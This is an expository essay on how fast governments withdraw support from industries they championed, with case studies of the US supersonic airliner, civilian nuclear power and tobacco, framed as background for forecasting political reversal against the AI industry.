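# How fast governments turn against technology industries they have championed

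## What it means to champion an industry and to turn against it

A government champions an industry when it supports it with money, purchases, legal protection, help with exports or public endorsement. Many industries keep this support for generations, but others lose it. The US government sponsored civilian nuclear power for two decades, then broke up the agency responsible for sponsoring it. The Chinese government spent years building up the country's internet companies before it fined and restructured them. How often and how fast such reversals happen now matters for artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2026 the White House still backs the AI industry, but many American voters and newly elected officials have moved against its data centers.

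How quickly governments turn against an industry depends on what counts as a reversal. They turn quickly if the first hostile speech counts, but most never turn if only an outright ban does.

### Five forms of support

An industry may enjoy several of these at once:

- Money: in 1963 the US government offered to pay three quarters of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner.
- Government purchases: military aircraft programs paid for technology that American manufacturers then reused in airliners, as Bugos explains in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (1976).
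- Legal protection: the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the owner of an American nuclear plant would have to pay after an accident.
- Export promotion: in the 1980s US trade officials threatened sanctions against Asian countries that kept out American cigarettes.
- Public endorsement: President Kennedy told the graduating class of the US Air Force Academy in June 1963 that the commitment to a supersonic airliner was "essential to a strong and forward-looking Nation", words that the State Department's Office of the Historian reprints in an *Editorial Note*.

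Merely leaving an industry alone does not count as championing it.

These forms of support also end in different ways. Congress has to approve most subsidies again each time they run out, so either chamber can end one by refusing. A legal shield with no expiry date stays in force until both chambers and the president agree to repeal it or a court strikes it down. Officials can give or withdraw praise freely. An industry that depends mainly on annual appropriations is therefore more exposed to a reversal than one protected by statute, even if officials praise both equally.

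### The turning scale

Official hostility has four levels. The lowest is criticism, when officials attack the industry in speeches, hearings or reviews but the government continues to support it. The second is loss of support, when the government cuts the industry's money, orders or legal protection. The third is binding restriction, when a law, rule or court order limits what firms may sell, to whom or how. The highest is a ban or phase-out. Governments can skip levels, and a bad enough accident can move an industry from the lowest to the highest in weeks.

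From here on, a "turn" means the first national decision that removes a main part of a championed industry's support or restricts its core business. Criticism alone does not count. State laws and city refusals of building permits don't count either, though they may help bring about a national decision. Deciding what is a "main part" or "core business" takes some judgment. For example, a rule about who may buy a product restricts the core business, but a rule about the wording on its package usually does not.

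### Two clocks

The time a government takes to turn against an industry can also be measured from two reasonable starting points. Measuring from when the government began championing the industry shows how long an industry can expect to keep its backers, but it includes years in which nobody had much reason to object. Measuring from the first strong public evidence of harm shows how long a government keeps supporting an industry once the case against it is public. Governments had supported tobacco since colonial times, but researchers firmly linked it to lung cancer only in 1950, so the first measure gives a figure in centuries and the second a figure in decades.

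The second clock starts only when the evidence is both strong and public. A study kept in a company's files does not start it, because voters and most officials cannot act on it. Neither does a single alarming story. Careful people can still disagree by years about the date, as the airliner below shows.

### "The government" is several bodies

Political scientists call a body with power to decide on an issue, such as a committee, agency, court, state or city, a venue. The United States has many venues that can act separately. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones trace most of the action behind the tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. In their account, large national changes grew out of isolated local decisions.

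So one venue can keep championing an industry while another restricts it, and it makes little sense to ask when "the government" changed its mind. Dating a turn by the first national decision solves only part of the problem, because national bodies also disagree with one another.

### The supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

The American supersonic transport, or SST, was an airliner meant to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. On June 4, 1963, the airline Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on the Concorde, the rival that Britain and France were building together. Kennedy announced an American program the next day, June 5, which is when the first clock starts. The government capped its spending at $750 million, meant to cover 75 percent of the cost, and expected manufacturers to pay the rest. According to Bugos, the US government had never before directly paid to develop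 a commercial aircraft.

In his message to Congress that month, Kennedy named three things that could justify stopping: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and too much public disturbance from sonic booms. A sonic boom is the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound. People on the ground hear it as an explosion, in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole flight path.

The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the program, tested the third danger in 1964 by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, causing eight booms a day for five months. *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, reports that 73 percent of the residents polled felt they could learn to tolerate the booms. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed damage claims, for which the government paid $218,000. Such figures reassured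 the FAA, and General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the program, still believed in 1968 that people would come to accept the noise. But more than a quarter of those polled did not feel they could learn to tolerate the booms, which were weaker than those planned for the airliner, and the opposition was public. The end of the tests, in the summer of 1964, is therefore the fairest start for the second clock.

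Someone who thinks damage to the atmosphere was the real harm would start the second clock much later, in May 1970. That month Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might raise the water content of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent and destroy some of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Until then most people in Washington had treated that idea as a scare story.

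As federal support grew, so did doubts inside the government. According to minutes cited in the National Archives' *What Happened to the American SST?* (2017), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the president's advisory committee at its first meeting, in April 1964, that he had no confidence the designs would ever lead to a profitable airplane. The manufacturers fought the 75 percent federal share, and it rose to 90 percent when Boeing and General Electric won the development contracts at the end of 1966. By April 1967 officials put the government's cost for the prototype stage at $1,144 million, well over Kennedy's ceiling. In October 1968 Boeing gave up the movable "swing-wing" that had won it the contract. The replacement design would have made a sonic boom about 40 percent more intense.

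President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. A panel of officials concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. A report by outside experts, named for the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Primack and von Hippel judged that all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping had been met by then. Nixon approved the program anyway on September 23, 1969, and the Garwin report stayed secret until August 1971. By the time Nixon approved the program, the airliner had been at the criticism level of the turning scale for more than five years without losing any funding.

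Congress turned against the supersonic airliner when the executive branch would not. For years it had voted heavily in the program's favor, partly because Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington State, Boeing's home, held committee posts from which they could reward or punish colleagues. In 1967 only nineteen senators voted against the money, by Magnuson's mocking count. That year William Shurcliff, who worked at an accelerator laboratory run by Harvard and MIT, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings, mailing press releases and maps of the areas the booms would reach. By 1970 environmental groups had made the airliner an election issue, and the deals that had protected it stopped working.

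In 1970 the House passed the funding by only 176 to 172. The Senate voted it down, 52 to 41, on December 3, 1970 (the date is from HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history). The House's support kept the project alive through the winter, but on March 18, 1971 the House voted against it, 218 to 204 and then 215 to 204 on a roll call, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. Six days later an amendment to restore the money failed in the Senate, 46 to 51, according to Voteview's record of Senate vote 23 in the 92nd Congress.

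On May 12, however, the House voted to continue the program with the money set aside for closing it. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (American Presidency Project), Nixon congratulated the members on reversing themselves and urged the Senate to follow. For one week the president and the House championed an industry that the Senate had cut off, until the Senate struck out the $85.3 million on May 19 by 58 to 37 (Voteview, vote 54).

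March 24, 1971, is the best date for the turn, because by then both chambers had refused the money. On the first clock, the turn took seven years and nine months. On the second, it took about six years and eight months counting from the end of the Oklahoma City tests, or ten months counting from Train's testimony. Using the December or the May vote instead would change these results by a few months at most, while the choice of what counts as the first strong evidence changes the second by almost six years.

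By the end, the program had cost about $1 billion, and the estimated price of each aircraft had risen from $10–15 million to $60–80 million. Closing the program cost another $97.3 million. Boeing and General Electric together received $85.3 million of that, the same amount the Senate had refused to spend on continuing it. HistoryLink reports 7,500 layoffs.

The government also turned against only one airliner, not the aerospace industry as a whole. T. A. Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999) recounts that in the same year, Congress and Nixon showed in a series of close votes that they would not let major aerospace companies wither, and Washington became involved in another troubled airliner, Lockheed's L-1011. NASA kept funding supersonic research through the 1970s, and in 1990 it launched a new program with Boeing and others to develop a supersonic airliner. The program had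 collapsed by early 1999, when Boeing saw no market for the plane and NASA needed the money for the space station, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

### Terms for a forecast

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. If governments had turned against five of twenty championed industries within twenty years, the base rate for that period would be 25 percent. The reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the current one, and choosing it is often the hardest part. The supersonic airliner, for example, belongs both to a class of federally funded prototypes and to the American aerospace industry, which kept most of its support. It is a poor comparison for an industry with millions of customers, because it never carried passengers and its support was nearly all money. Famous reversals are also a poor sample, because people write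 histories of industries that fell from favor and seldom of those that did not.

The hazard rate is the chance that a turn happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a steady hazard of 5 percent a year, an industry has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a turn (0.95 to the tenth power). Real hazards are rarely steady. The airliner's was close to zero for most of the 1960s and very high by the end of 1970.

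A leading indicator is a measurable sign that tends to change before a government turns against an industry. The majority in the House, for example, shrank from lopsided in late 1969 to four votes in 1970, close to a year before the turn. This one case proves little, though, because many programs survive a narrow vote.

### Overdue turns and mistaken ones

How quickly a government turned against an industry does not show whether it was right to do so. Few people now defend how long governments waited to act against tobacco and asbestos, and many energy and climate specialists think it is a mistake to close sound nuclear plants.

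The refusal to pay for supersonic flight looks sensible in hindsight, since the Concorde once had more than 100 orders and only 14 ever flew in service. The FAA now wants to undo the other decision against supersonic flight, its 1973 ban (some accounts say 1972) on civil supersonic flight over land. It announced a proposed noise standard in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), following an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2025. Public comments closed on August 17, 2026, and the order calls for final noise standards by June 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes the agency as calling its old ban "outdated" and "no longer appropriate".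 The FAA argues that newer flight techniques can keep the boom from reaching the ground, which is a reason to lift the ban now but doesn't settle whether it was wrong in 1973.

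## How a protected industry loses its protection: nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power had far deeper support than the supersonic airliner. For two decades the US government gave it money, fuel, laboratories, a cap on accident liability and a federal agency whose job included promoting it. Congress abolished that agency in 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people remember as the industry's downfall. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power as a main example in their theory of how governments start protecting an industry and later stop.

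### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

Most policies barely change for decades, and then a few change drastically within several years. Jones and Baumgartner (2010), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, explain both with the idea of a policy monopoly, a small group of officials and firms that controls policy on an industry and shares a favorable picture of it.

A policy monopoly forms during a wave of enthusiasm. Politicians become convinced that a new technology will serve an aim nobody in politics can openly oppose, such as economic growth or independence from foreign powers. They set up agencies and committees to develop it, often before it has any serious opponents. The people who run those bodies deal with the industry every day. Everyone else approves or doesn't care, so few outsiders interfere, and experts discourage those who try by telling them the questions are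 too technical.

While the monopoly lasts, small disturbances barely change policy. A complaint goes to a friendly committee, and the agency adjusts a rule. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat.

Critics break the monopoly by changing how the public sees the industry. Any industry can be described accurately in several ways. A reactor makes electricity without smoke, and it also makes waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years. Critics can succeed without converting the industry's supporters if they convince people who had ignored the subject that it concerns them. A judge or the chair of a health committee has little reason to intervene in nuclear power as an engineering program, but good reason to investigate it as a hazard.

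Once critics get involved, the industry's friends no longer decide everything, and positive feedback makes each change easier than the last. A hostile hearing makes news, the news worries voters, and worried voters attract more politicians, who hold more hearings. The overlapping powers of American government normally slow change, but at this stage they speed it up, because a critic who loses in Congress can try a court or a state legislature. The winners then write new rules and create new agencies, which remain after the public has lost interest.

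The industry can fight back at every step, and often succeeds. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) add in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a place on the national agenda makes a major change possible but does not guarantee it. Their theory is therefore better at explaining why protection fails suddenly than at predicting when it will.

### Atoms for peace, 1953 to 1967

On December 8, 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful uses. At home, a 1946 law reserved nuclear technology for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian federal agency, and Congress had to replace it before any company could own a reactor. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history by the Department of Energy's own historians, describes a debate that lasted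 more than six months and included one of the longest Senate filibusters in history. In its account, both parties wanted nuclear plants built but disagreed over whether private companies or the government should control them. Eisenhower signed the new law on August 30, 1954.

From then on the AEC both promoted reactors and licensed them, and a single committee of both chambers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw its work. The government owned the reactor at the first full-scale plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The reactor cost $55 million, and the local utility contributed $5 million. From 1955 the AEC invited companies to build and own reactors. It lent them the fuel, opened its laboratories to them and helped pay for development.

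The public image of nuclear power was just as favorable. *Who Killed Nuclear Energy* cites Disney's 1957 television program "Our Friend the Atom", a General Electric exhibit for children at the 1964 World's Fair, and the prediction by Lewis Strauss, an early AEC chairman, that electricity would become "too cheap to meter".

By the mid-1960s the policy seemed to have worked. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek that it expected to run more cheaply than one burning conventional fuel. Other utilities followed, in what a history hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the "great bandwagon market". By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the largest commercial plant then running produced 255 megawatts. Holl and colleagues write that designers lacked operating experience at that size, so they were extrapolating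 about safety and reliability.

### The commission loses control, 1966 to 1974

Opposition began locally. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Neither this nor the partial meltdown of the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966 changed national policy.

The industry's first big setback came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider environmental damage, but the AEC held that it was responsible only for radiation hazards. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, led by the attorney Anthony Roisman, argued that it also had to weigh other harm, such as damage from the hot water that plants discharge. A federal appeals court agreed with them on July 23, 1971. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted to give the agency a different image and chose not to appeal. His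 staff rewrote the licensing procedures, and a large backlog built up.

In the same year the AEC learned from experiments that emergency core cooling systems, which flood an overheating reactor with water, might not work as designed. It issued interim standards, which critics challenged in hearings that lasted a year and a half. Holl and colleagues credit those hearings with awakening national concern about reactor safety. Meanwhile, local residents, state officials and a Kansas congressman, Joe Skubitz, forced the AEC to give up its plan to bury waste in the state's salt mines.

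A court, a public rule-making and a state had each taken over part of a decision that the AEC and the Joint Committee used to make between themselves. Critics also intervened in licensing hearings and put proposals for moratoriums on state ballots, as Williams recounts in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*.

Critics could easily attack the double role of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because an agency that promotes reactors has a conflict of interest when it judges their safety. President Nixon proposed in June 1973 to split the agency. The Arab oil embargo that autumn overshadowed the debates in Congress, and the bill's supporters argued that an independent regulator would end the charge of bias. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It abolished the AEC, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research to a separate agency.

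This is the best date for the American turn, though it is debatable. The industry's sponsor no longer judged its safety, but federal funding continued. In late 1973 the AEC's chairman had proposed spending more than $4 billion of a $10 billion energy research budget on nuclear power. A month after Ford signed the act, a federal energy plan still called for nuclear plants to provide 30 to 40 percent of the country's generating capability within ten to fifteen years.

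The date is later if only lost money or restricted business counts. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred the reprocessing of spent fuel and delayed the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. The breeder had been the government's top nuclear priority since the 1960s. In October 1983 the Senate refused to keep paying for the demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee.

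The 1974 act came almost 21 years after Eisenhower's speech. On the second clock, it came about three years after the cooling tests, or eight years after the partial meltdown near Detroit. The tests are the better starting point because they cast doubt on a safety system that other reactors also relied on.

### What moved first

Baumgartner and Jones wanted to measure this process as well as describe it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their book, lists eight issues, including pesticides and child abuse, that they traced over periods of 50 to 80 years. They coded magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of periodicals, along with New York Times articles and records of congressional hearings. For each magazine article they asked, in effect, whether its title would please a supporter of the industry. They also counted the hearings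 and recorded which committees held them and how critical the hearings were.

In the nuclear power data, magazine titles turned mostly critical around the end of the 1960s. Congressional hearings multiplied in the 1970s and spread from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to many other committees. This suggests that the press shifted a few years before Congress, but it does not prove that the press caused the later changes, since reporters were partly covering lawsuits and disputes among the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists. In federal crime policy, press coverage, public worry and hearings all rose together in the late 1960s, and Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which was the primary cause.

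The dated decisions show the order more plainly.

| Date | What changed | Time before Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| July 1971 | A federal court widens the AEC's environmental duties | 7 years 8 months |
| October 1974 | Congress and President Ford abolish the AEC | 4 years 5 months |
| 1975 | Reactor orders collapse | about 4 years |
| April 1977 | President Carter defers reprocessing and delays the breeder | almost 2 years |
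| March 1979 | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island | |
| After the accident | Opponents of new plants become a majority in one poll series | |

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States fell suddenly in the mid-1970s. Utilities ordered close to 40 reactors a year in 1973 and 1974, according to *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power*, and officials projected 1,000 working reactors by 2000. From 1975 utilities ordered only a handful a year, and after 1978 they ordered none for decades. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

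The general public was among the last to change its mind. In 1971, 58 percent of Americans told pollsters they would accept a nuclear plant in their community (Los Angeles Times, 1994). A Cambridge poll taken just before the Three Mile Island accident found 53 percent in favor of more plants and 29 percent against. Opponents became a majority only after the accident (The Wilson Quarterly, *Nuclear Power in America*). Gallup did not find a majority against nuclear energy until 2016 (Physics Today, *Pushing the greenies to confront their nuclear contradictions*), but it asks whether people favor using nuclear energy at all, which is easier to support than building another plant.

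The courts and Congress acted while most Americans still approved of nuclear power. A determined minority with lawyers and a place to sue was enough to bring this about. Anyone watching national approval ratings would have had almost no warning of the events of 1974.

### Did costs end the orders?

Many energy economists would object that politics had little to do with the end of reactor orders. Electricity demand grew far more slowly after the 1973 embargo than utilities had planned, and construction costs kept rising. Cost estimates were already proving too optimistic before the end of the 1960s, as Holl and colleagues acknowledge, and utilities had ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run. On this view, the orders would have stopped even if nobody had sued the AEC.

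Regulators are often blamed for much of the rise in cost. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that looks for technologies societies have declined to use, found that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The study identifies rule changes during construction as especially damaging. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. France's government committed to nuclear power after the oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, and only a couple of plants there have ever been canceled.

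Neither explanation accounts for the whole record. The ninefold rise also reflects factors besides regulation, such as the difficulty of building much larger plants, and Korean builders pay lower wages and repeat the same design. AI Impacts is also unsure why the rules became so strict. Orders collapsed in 1975, the NRC's first year, which is too early for the rules of the late 1970s to have caused it. Slower demand and the licensing backlog that began in 1971 are better explanations. The later rules do more to explain why orders stayed near zero even after demand recovered.

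The two causes reinforced each other. Licensing delays added interest charges to plants that were already over budget, and expensive plants had less support from state governments. This does not explain the 1974 act, because Congress passed it while utilities were still ordering plants at close to the record rate.

### When an accident changes policy

Three Mile Island was a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. In a 1997 book, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to his summary in *Thomas A. Birkland* (Scholars Strategy Network), more news coverage and more damage are both associated with more attention to the problem. What happens next depends on the existing politics of the issue.

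Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts two American accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil on the coast of Alaska, and outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The public could not see the effects of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power, so each side interpreted the accident to fit its existing beliefs. The activist Ralph Nader called it "the beginning of the end of nuclear power in this country", while defenders pointed out that the plant's safeguards had contained the damage.

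The Three Mile Island accident changed regulation. President Carter and the NRC each appointed a commission to investigate. The NRC got new leadership and drew up an action plan for safer plants, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. The historical thesis *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* treats the accident as the start of much stricter operating standards rather than a blow to the industry's survival. That is a fair reading for the plants already running. Orders for new plants had dried up before the accident, so it cannot have stopped them.

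Other governments reacted differently to Three Mile Island. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* follows opinion and policy in Sweden, France and West Germany through the oil embargo, Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Three Mile Island barely changed French or West German policy, but Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and its parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010. Sweden later dropped the deadline and still runs reactors. Italy voted in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the anti-nuclear side won each of three questions with 70 to 80 percent of the vote. All four Italian plants had closed by 1990.

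An accident seems most likely to change policy where organized opponents already have a proposal ready and a vote is close. The outcome also depends a good deal on veto points, the bodies that must consent to a change. A referendum bypasses most of them. This pattern is based on a few countries, and other explanations would also fit it.

### Germany, 2010 and 2011

Germany shows how quickly an accident can undo official support. Its anti-nuclear movement grew out of local resistance to a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s and helped create the Green Party. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, which was Germany's first turn by the definition used here. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government partly reversed that decision in autumn 2010, extending reactors' working lives by an average of twelve years.

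On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Three days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a policy, less than a year old, that extended the operating lives of Germany's reactors. The next day the government ordered the oldest reactors offline. On March 27 the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a German state government for the first time. At the end of June parliament voted to close every reactor in the country by 2022.

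Fukushima made an already unpopular decision harder to defend two weeks before an election, though nothing about German reactors had changed in those three days. The alternative was easy to adopt because an earlier government had legislated it. Merkel also led a parliamentary majority, so she faced fewer veto points than an American president would have. The United States and France left their nuclear policies largely unchanged after the accident. Japan, where it happened, shut all its reactors but began to restart some of them a few years later.

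Germany kept to its decision to close its reactors after the alarm had faded, and the energy shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures only until April 2023. AI Impacts cites economists who estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The economists put the yearly savings from reduced waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion. Voters who disliked living near reactors may have valued the closures much more highly than these estimates suggest.

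### Official support returns

Nuclear power has since regained much of its official backing, and the first steps in the United States drew little attention. Wisconsin repealed its ban on new plants in 2016 with so little dispute that the press barely covered it. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018), which draws on interviews with people in politics and in the industry's public relations, found a concerted effort to control how the repeal was presented. Low attention had protected the industry in the 1950s, and it helped again in Wisconsin.

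On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy, which aim to raise American capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One of them told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. That moves the agency toward the combined role of promoter and regulator that Congress split up in 1974, and critics have raised the same objection as their predecessors did. The orders cited national security and the electricity needs of AI data centers as reasons to build.

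Europe and Japan have also moved back toward nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Early in 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa site, the company's first restart since the disaster. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake.

These reversals have been easier to announce than to carry out. Germany has been dismantling its closed plants, so a chancellor who supports nuclear power cannot simply restart them. In the United States, only two reactors begun since 1978 have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Utilities that remember the 1970s want protection against cost overruns before they order more. The American industry waited about half a century after the 1974 act for a president to champion it this strongly again.

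## Harm that takes decades to show: tobacco and asbestos

Cigarettes and asbestos kill people one at a time, decades after first exposure, and often through diseases that have other causes. This made them harder to campaign against than nuclear power, whose opponents could sue over a planned reactor before it started operating. In 1910, Alton Ochsner, then an American medical student, was called to watch the autopsy of a lung cancer patient because such cases were so rare. Several decades later, after millions of Americans had taken up mass-produced cigarettes, he was treating many such patients as a chest surgeon.

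By the time researchers could measure the damage, the tobacco and asbestos industries had so many customers, workers and farmers that politicians could not ignore them. The industries also had enough money to pay for research that made the harm seem uncertain.

### What Washington gave tobacco growers

Tobacco was the most important export of Britain's American colonies, some of which kept accounts in it. Modern federal support began in the Great Depression. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 raised tobacco prices by limiting the crop, and in 1934 Congress passed a Tobacco Control Act to deter farmers from undercutting the scheme by growing too much. After the Supreme Court found parts of the 1933 act unconstitutional, Congress passed a replacement in 1938 that lasted, with amendments, until 2004.

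The Surgeon General's *Economic Approaches*, a chapter of a 2000 report, explains how the system worked. The secretary of agriculture estimated how much American tobacco would sell at a price above a guaranteed minimum, and the government divided that amount among farms as quotas. A farmer who found no buyer at the minimum price could hand the crop to a cooperative as security for a government loan. If the tobacco later sold for less than the loan, the farmer did not have to make up the difference. Growers voted every three years on whether to keep the program, and keeping it required a two-thirds majority.

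Price support raised the price of tobacco leaf by limiting the crop, so it did not make cigarettes cheaper. It mattered mainly because it gave so many families a stake in federal tobacco policy. In 1964 some 330,000 American farms grew tobacco, and for decades almost the only way to start was to buy or rent a farm that already had a quota. Kentucky and North Carolina grew about two thirds of the crop, so their members of Congress had a strong reason to protect the program. Growers, the agriculture committees and the Department of Agriculture formed a policy monopoly much like the one around nuclear power. The department also spent about $6.6 million a year on research into growing, processing and marketing tobacco (Womach 2006, *Tobacco-Related Programs and Activities of the U.S. Department of Agriculture*).

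### Paying for doubt

The second clock for tobacco starts in 1950, when newspapers widely reported studies that found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among similar people without the disease. Critics could object that the patients remembered their habits differently, so researchers next followed large groups of healthy people over time. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that, among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of nonsmokers.

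In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met and, with advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a common strategy, which the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) describes in detail. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and published a "Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country that declared their commitment to public health. They hired a respected scientist, Clarence Cook Little, to lead the committee and publicly question the evidence that smoking was harmful. Much of the research they paid for avoided the health effects of smoking or looked for other causes of disease. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) reports that some of it blamed pet birds for lung cancer.

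Their main argument, made by Little and others, was that statistics alone could not establish a cause and that scientists first had to explain how cancer arises. All the evidence from humans was statistical, because no one could assign people at random to smoke for thirty years. Some independent scientists agreed, which made the argument more persuasive. In 1959 a group of leading public health scientists answered the objections one by one. They concluded that the evidence would be beyond dispute if cigarettes were new and did not support a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion".

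The campaign only needed to keep people in doubt, not convince them that cigarettes were safe. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83 percent of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41 percent believed that it did. In 1966 more than 60 percent of smokers agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". Doctors, who were better able to judge the studies, reacted sooner. The share of doctors who smoked fell from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent in 1964.

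In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, group that testimony with later arguments for delay on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and call the pattern a "Deny and Delay Playbook". In all of their historical examples, the doubters turned out to be wrong. The paper does not count how often officials were right to wait, so the examples show how an industry can delay action but not how often a call for more evidence is insincere.

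Public doubt can explain only part of the delay. About 70 percent of Americans accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1970s, and about 90 percent did in the 1990s, but Congress did not let a federal agency regulate cigarettes until 2009.

### A warning label and a broadcast ban

On January 11, 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry released an expert committee's finding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. He chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule, and in June it announced that cigarette packages and advertisements would have to warn that smoking is dangerous.

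Congress stepped in before the rule took effect. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, the first federal law on smoking and health, required a small-print warning on the side of the package, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but none in advertisements. It also protected the companies from stricter rules by barring the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969 and by preempting other package labels, so no state or city could demand a stronger one. Representative John Moss of California accused colleagues of legislating "to the whims of a special interest", according to the Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, another chapter of the 2000 report.

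In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that broadcasters who ran cigarette commercials also had to give airtime to the case against smoking. The three big networks aired 1,300 antismoking messages for free in 1968. Yearly consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970.

Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, starting January 2, 1971. Broadcasters challenged the ban in court, but the cigarette companies did not. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who dissented when the court upheld the ban, predicted that it would help the companies because the free antismoking messages would disappear along with the commercials. The messages largely disappeared, and consumption rose for a while. The companies moved their advertising money to print, and the five largest increased their spending on magazine advertising from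 $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976.

### Thirty-nine years of two policies

From 1965 to 2004 the federal government warned people about cigarettes or restricted their marketing while it supported the farmers who grew the tobacco. The two policies often advanced in the same years. (Flue-cured and burley are the two main kinds of tobacco in American cigarettes.)

| Period | Against smoking | For growers and exporters |
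|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning label | Flue-cured growers get quotas by weight instead of acreage, which give them more flexibility |
| 1971 | The broadcast advertising ban takes effect | Burley growers get the same change |
| 1984–1996 | Congress requires stronger warnings and bans smoking on domestic flights | US trade officials press Asian countries to buy American cigarettes, and total exports reach 240 billion a year |
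| 1998–2003 | The companies settle with the states | Congress pays growers $852 million for lost sales |

The agriculture committees handled quotas and other committees handled labels and advertising, so no single body had to reconcile the two policies. From 1982, defenders of the tobacco program could also answer critics by pointing to a law that made growers pay a fee to cover the program's losses. But Congress twice relieved the program of its obligations on unsold stocks, at a cost of about $1 billion. Womach puts the government's net spending on tobacco support from 1982 to 2005 at $1.57 billion.

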